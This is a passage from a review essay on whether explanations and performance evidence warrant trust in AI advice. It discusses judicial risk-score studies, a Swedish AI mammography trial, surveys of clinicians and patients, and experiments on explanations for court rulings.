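A judge who was lenient toward a 20-year-old with a high score may have fully believed the prediction. An explanation that his age had raised the score would not have changed her mind, and might have given her another reason to depart from it. His age affected both the score and her decision, but the score was a prediction of what he would do, while she was deciding how much punishment he deserved.

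Some of the departures are harder to defend. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. This was partly why the racial gap in sentencing grew in the courts where judges responded most to the low-risk recommendation. Black defendants also had higher scores on average than other defendants. Across the state, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps in sentencing, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants.

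The score may also have predicted reoffending too poorly to reduce crime much. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could not build a model that explained more than 3% of the variation in reoffending. They also considered whether prison made high-risk people more likely to offend later, which could have cancelled out the benefit of locking them up, but their data did not support this.

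A departure that looks like a judge's distrust of the tool may have begun as a plea bargain. Most felony convictions in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and the prosecutor and defence lawyer often agree on a sentence before the judge sees the case. They had the risk scores while they negotiated.

### When following the advice is not trust

Kentucky had even less success getting judges to follow a tool. A 2011 law made release without financial bail the default for defendants with a low or moderate risk score, though judges could still decide otherwise. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that full compliance would have raised the pretrial release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points. The rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. The median judge released only 37% of these defendants without financial bail.

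Judges have a reason to be strict however well the tool works. Kentucky's trial judges must win elections to keep their jobs, and voters are much more likely to hear about a released defendant who commits a serious crime than about a person who sat in jail unnecessarily. A judge could therefore believe that a defendant is low-risk and still demand bail.

Political pressure can also make judges follow a tool more closely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. An approaching election does not make an algorithm more accurate, so this extra reliance was not warranted trust.

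A recommendation may also protect a judge from political blame for leniency. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studies a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently by making leniency less risky for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, for example, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release.

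Something similar may have happened with Virginia's separate score for sex offenders. The score could only raise the maximum sentence in the guidelines, by 50%, 100% or 300%, and people just above a cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than people just below it. Yet sentences for rape fell overall after Virginia introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from criticism for leniency, but they did not test this directly.

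Court records of whether judges followed or overrode an AI's recommendation are poor evidence of whether they trusted it. Researchers would also need to know what each judge believed about the defendant's risk and what else she was trying to achieve.

### Judges who beat the algorithm

Overrides are easier to evaluate when the law gives judges only one aim. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, these judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again.

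The judges had training in how the scoring worked and received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation and all the factors the algorithm used. They still overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could use other judges' releases to estimate how the people a judge jailed would have behaved if released.

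On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. The estimates can show how large these groups were, but generally not which judges were in each.

The better judges' advantage seems to have come from information that the algorithm did not have. They did not override it more often than the other judges, and they used its factors in much the same way. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, whereas the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

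Judges' hidden aims do not seem to explain the results. The researchers found similar patterns when they counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and education levels. Judges might still have had some other aim, but the law did not allow them to pursue it.

The PSA's strictness could explain why this study seems to conflict with the trial in Dane County, where following the tool would have led to more unnecessary bail. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the Dane County cases, while judges without the printout imposed it in 25%. A tool that much stricter would lead to more unnecessary bail even if it ranked defendants as well as the judges did. The two studies also involved different tools and courts.

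The 10% of judges are the best evidence that a person with an algorithm can do better than the algorithm alone. They also support Buijsman's point that a judge needs to know what a score leaves out. But the other 90% received the same list of factors and the same training, so this knowledge was not enough. Because every judge received the list, the study cannot show whether it helped.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed this research and conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions, and that there is little evidence about when overrides make decisions better or worse.

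### Mammograms in Sweden

The strongest field evidence for trusting AI based on its performance comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, the AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the scores and, on mammograms that scored 8 or more, marks over suspicious areas. The marks did not explain why the AI had marked an area.

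Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, and did not produce more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that it also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The percentages depend on cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. These cancers reveal many mistakes that neither the AI nor the radiologists noticed at the time, so the trial did not have to treat a radiologist's opinion as the correct answer. It also tested the software and people together on the decision they would make in practice. A hospital with similar patients, equipment and staff would have good grounds for extrinsic trust in this system, even if nobody there could explain its scores.

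Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. A programme can raise its detection rate by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed anyone, so a clear fall in cancers between screenings would be better evidence that the AI was finding dangerous ones earlier.

The trial also cannot show whether the marks helped. The AI's score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so some of the benefit may have come from giving more attention to the riskiest cases. A judge can ignore a risk score, but in this trial the score affected a woman's care before a radiologist decided whether to believe it.

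### Radiologists and unexplained results

AI advice has no effect if doctors ignore it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. In all three departments, the tools' results often conflicted with a radiologist's first judgement and came with no explanation, which left the radiologist less certain.

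The radiologists who looked for lung cancer investigated their disagreements with the tool by comparing what they knew with its results, and they regularly used those results in their final diagnoses. Radiologists in the other two departments did not investigate such disagreements, and the tools had little influence on their decisions.

This is a drawback of opaque tools. But the lung radiologists found a way to use unexplained results, perhaps partly because a possible nodule marked on a scan is easier to check than an estimate of bone age.

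The three departments differed in their tools and tasks, so the study does not show that explanations would have changed what happened in the other two. The researchers also studied how radiologists worked, not whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

Doctors also depart from advice when the reasons for it are available. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies of medical guidelines. In a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many physicians' decisions were no better than random. In a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues, physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they knew more. These guidelines did not come from AI, but the findings suggest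 that doctors override advice for many reasons besides not understanding it.

Missing information about the patient may be as much of a problem as missing information about the model. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, which Angelova and colleagues also describe, AI predictions made radiologists more likely on average to reach a correct decision only when the radiologists also received contextual information about the case.

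### The comparison that field studies leave out

These field studies provide a good deal of evidence about the effects of AI advice but almost none about the effects of explaining it, because none of them compared the same advice with and without an explanation. In Dane County, judges received the scores, the recommendation and the supporting facts together or received nothing. Virginia introduced its score and its cover sheet at the same time. In the mid-Atlantic city, every judge received the same kind of report. The Swedish trial tested the AI's scores, its marks and a new way of assigning radiologists together.

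A court could separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation with a small change to the Dane County design. Some judges would receive no advice, some would receive only the recommendation, and others would receive the recommendation with the facts and points behind it. The difference between the last two groups would be the effect of the explanation.

Such a trial would have to be large. In the 1,891 cases from Dane County, the whole printout changed agreement by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. An explanation alone would probably have a smaller effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change with similar data, researchers would need a total of about 15,000 cases in the two groups that received advice. Testing whether the explanation made decisions more accurate could take even more cases, because mistakes are harder to measure than agreement.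 A study of 15,000 cases is possible in medicine, since the Swedish trial enrolled seven times that many women. Later diagnoses can also show which medical decisions were right.

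## What clinicians, patients and the public say about trust

Asking people whether they trust an AI system is much cheaper than running a trial with 15,000 cases. Their answers may help predict whether doctors will use the system and whether the public will tolerate it in court, but they are a poor guide to whether it deserves trust.

### Ten studies of clinicians' trust

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, searched for studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' trust. They screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found only ten that qualified:

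| Effect of explanations on trust | Studies | Participants in each |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 5 | 10, 31, 86 and 295 (one study gave no number) |
| Raised or lowered it, depending on the explanation | 2 | 24 and 41 |
| None | 2 | 13 and 223 |
| Inconclusive | 1 | 2 |

All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. The largest was a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, in which those who found an AI's results easier to understand were also more inclined to trust it. Explanations may have built that trust, or physicians who already liked AI may have rated everything about it highly. In another study, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people can be wrong about what changed their minds.

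Six of the ten studies used only rating scales, two used only interviews, and two used both. The questions varied widely. One study used radiologists' confidence as a measure of trust, although a radiologist can be confident because she has ignored the AI. Most questions were about whether the system seemed clear and capable, and only two studies also looked at feelings towards it. None tried to establish how much trust the clinicians should have had, so a rise in trust could have been an improvement or a mistake.

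Two of the studies show how misleading a single measure can be. Gaube and colleagues (2023) found that marks on X-rays had little or no effect on doctors' trust, yet doctors who were not radiologists made more accurate diagnoses with them. A hospital that measured only trust would have thought the marks useless. Naiseh and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but no better at identifying wrong ones, so measuring only acceptance would have made the explanations look more helpful than they were.

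### The explanations clinicians prefer

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* (Alam and Mueller, 2021) describes a survey from the early days of medical software, in which physicians and non-physicians most wanted the software to explain its diagnoses. They rated avoiding incorrect diagnoses among the least important properties. In a later survey, accuracy mattered more to physicians, but understanding the system's reasoning was still a top concern.

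*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of explanation for software that predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital. The study took place at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, where ten clinicians, half from emergency medicine and half from infectious diseases, each saw ten past cases. Two of the explanations were post-hoc accounts of an opaque model, one using SHAP's feature weights and the other a small decision tree. The third came from a Bayesian network, an interpretable model that connects factors through probabilities.

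For each explanation, the clinicians rated how far they agreed with two statements, "I find the explanation intuitively understandable" and "The explanation helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand". They preferred SHAP because it was simple. This raises a difficulty for Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, since the clinicians preferred a post-hoc explanation to one from an interpretable model. Two clinicians rated each case, but no pair reached even moderate agreement about any of the three methods.

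Bergomi and colleagues chose the cases so that 50 of the 100 predictions the clinicians judged were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but they still agreed with 86% of the 100. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 wrong ones.

A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital did with the patient during the pandemic, a decision a doctor could reasonably disagree with. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have made them less watchful. Everyone saw explanations, so the study cannot show whether the explanations caused the agreement. It does show that clinicians' ratings of how helpful an explanation is are weak evidence that it helps them decide correctly.

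### What patients want

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of patients, covering 13,806 people at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The patients generally supported using AI but preferred explainable systems and physician-led decisions. The hospitals surveyed patients who were convenient to reach, not a random sample, so the results may not represent patients in any of these countries.

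It is easy to ask for explanations when they don't require giving up accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes two studies that asked people to weigh one against the other, with apparently conflicting results. In the first, by Haggenmüller and colleagues, explainability accounted for 26.6% of dermatology patients' preferences between AI systems, and diagnostic accuracy accounted for 20.6%. The second, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021), reports on two citizens' juries, in which members of the public learn about an issue and discuss it. When the jurors had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86–92% chose the more accurate one for healthcare. For criminal justice, they preferred the more explainable one.

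Part of the conflict may come from how researchers calculate the percentages in surveys like the dermatology one. The usual formula is:

importance of a feature = difference in appeal between its best and worst versions ÷ sum of these differences for all features

The dermatology patients' answers do not show that they would accept more wrong diagnoses in return for explanations, because how much patients seem to care about accuracy depends on the range a survey offers. Accuracy will seem fairly unimportant if the AI systems are all between 90% and 95% accurate, since they will differ little in appeal. The same patients would seem to care much more about accuracy if the range were 60% to 95%.

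In the same survey, 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on an AI if neither the clinician nor the patient could trace how it reached its decisions. Some of them might be satisfied if their doctor could do so, even if they could not. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), an interview study, reports a similar view from clinicians who use software to read heart traces. They guessed that patients want an accurate system that clinicians can trust, and a clinician who takes responsibility. One said that explaining things to patients usually just makes them more anxious.

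Patients may also want explanations more at some times than at others. Alam and Mueller asked 80 students to play patients of a simulated AI system called MediBot. It diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome and recommended a diet. When the symptoms persisted for weeks, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease. Students who saw the reasons for each decision were more satisfied than the others around the time the diagnosis changed, but the two groups differed little before or afterwards.

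Another group saw only an introduction to how MediBot works, which included a warning that its first diagnosis could be wrong. By the end, these students understood why the diagnosis had changed better than students who got no explanations did, but they had been no more satisfied along the way. Satisfaction with an AI is therefore not a reliable sign of understanding it. MediBot always made the best diagnosis it could from the information it had, so the satisfied students had some reason to be satisfied. The experiment did not test whether equally fluent explanations from a system that used its information poorly would have satisfied them just as well.

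### Explaining an unfavourable court ruling

People tend to be wary of AI in court. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports two experiments with 1,822 people, who recognised that algorithmic judges could be fast and cheap but trusted human judges more. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered AI judges less fair than human judges, but the gap narrowed when the AI gave people a hearing or reached decisions they could interpret.

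Those experiments concerned AI that replaces a judge. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin studied AI that assists one, according to a press release of 10 November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that was decided with help from AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. All the answers are on seven-point scales:

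| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

These are large changes for a short text. But if the scales ran from 1 to 7, the midpoint was 4, so explanations moved people from distrust to roughly neutral. They were still more inclined to appeal than not.

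The experiment does not show whether the explanations helped people judge the ruling or just accept it, because the groups differed only in what they read, not in whether the ruling was right. Two results suggest that people just accepted it. A general explanation of how an AI works gives little information about whether it made a mistake in a particular case, but it reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as the 0.93-point reduction from an explanation of the recommendation itself.

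The researchers also estimate that feeling respected accounted for 61–72% of the link between explanations and trust. They did not randomise how respected people felt, so this share is uncertain. Respect is valuable in itself, but a court can treat a defendant respectfully and still sentence him using someone else's criminal record.

The difference matters because discouraging appeals is harmful if the rulings are wrong. Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable rulings, 20 of which contain a serious mistake. These invented figures show two ways in which explanations could reduce the number of appeals from 60 to 40:

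| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 of 20 | 48 of 80 |
| Explanation makes people more accepting | 8 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Explanation helps people judge | 18 of 20 | 22 of 80 |

The court saves the same work either way, but four more people live with a wrong ruling in the second row, and six fewer do in the third. To tell the two apart, researchers could give some participants a sound ruling and others a ruling with a mistake that the explanation reveals, such as listing a conviction that isn't theirs. An explanation that helps people judge should raise trust in the sound ruling and lower it in the mistaken one. Another group could read a polite explanation with no useful content. If it worked as well as the real one, the effect could hardly come from the content.

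A court could count successful appeals per 100 rulings with and without explanations. If appeal judges recognised every mistake, the count in the example would fall from 12 to 8 if explanations only made people more accepting of rulings, and rise to 18 if they helped people tell whether a ruling was right.

The participants in Dublin's experiment were not facing prison, and there is very little evidence from people who were. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a UK review, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases AI had helped to triage, advise on or decide. The field studies in Dane County and Virginia measured what happened to defendants, not what they thought of their scores. Eric Loomis went to court to find out how COMPAS had produced his score, but he may not be typical. A real defendant has much more to gain from an appeal than someone imagining a case,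 and may be harder to reassure.

### When trust rises for a good system and a bad one

Reported trust still matters in practice. Doctors may not use even an accurate system if they do not trust it. Busch and colleagues point out that patients who trust AI may be more likely to follow the care it supports. Chen and colleagues connect perceived fairness with people's willingness to obey the law, so a court that seems unfair may weaken that willingness even when its rulings are right. But warranted trust depends on how well a system works, and people can accept a system for other reasons.

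de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, tested both. They had 211 people play an online game in which an AI recommended eating or avoiding each of 12 mushrooms. Players found out after every choice whether it had been a good one. Each person played once with an AI that was 96% accurate in testing and once with one that was 60% accurate. Some saw feature weights from LIME, some saw counterfactuals, and the rest saw no explanation.

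After each game, the players rated the AI from 0 to 7 on eight qualities, such as reliability and competence. On average they gave the accurate AI 5.34 and the inaccurate one 4.05, so their trust did respond to accuracy. LIME explanations raised the average rating from 4.50 to 4.98, and the researchers found no sign that this increase depended on which AI the players were rating. The extra trust was not warranted, because the explanations made even the inaccurate AI seem more trustworthy. The Dublin researchers did not test an inaccurate system, and their participants might have gained just as much trust in one.

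One of the eight qualities was transparency, which an explanation could improve without making anyone trust the advice more. Transparency cannot account for the whole increase, because its rating alone would have had to rise by almost four points. When de Brito Duarte and colleagues asked directly about trust, the increase was similar but could have been due to chance.

The players' choices tell a different story:

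| | No explanation | LIME explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the accurate AI | 84% | 93% |
| Followed the inaccurate AI | 84% | 75% |

Without explanations, players followed both systems equally often. With LIME, they followed the good one more and the bad one less, as they should if their trust was warranted. The researchers warn that explanations may cause overreliance on a poor system, but they base this on the ratings, and the players' choices conflict with it. They suggest that LIME showed players how uncertain the weaker AI was. If so, displaying its confidence without reasons might have worked as well. The players also got immediate feedback, which judges and many doctors do not.

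The opposite happened when the stakes were higher. In the riskier version of the game, a second poisonous mushroom killed the player's character. Players rated the inaccurate AI lower than in the safer version (3.68 compared with 4.41), but followed its advice almost as often (79% compared with 81%).
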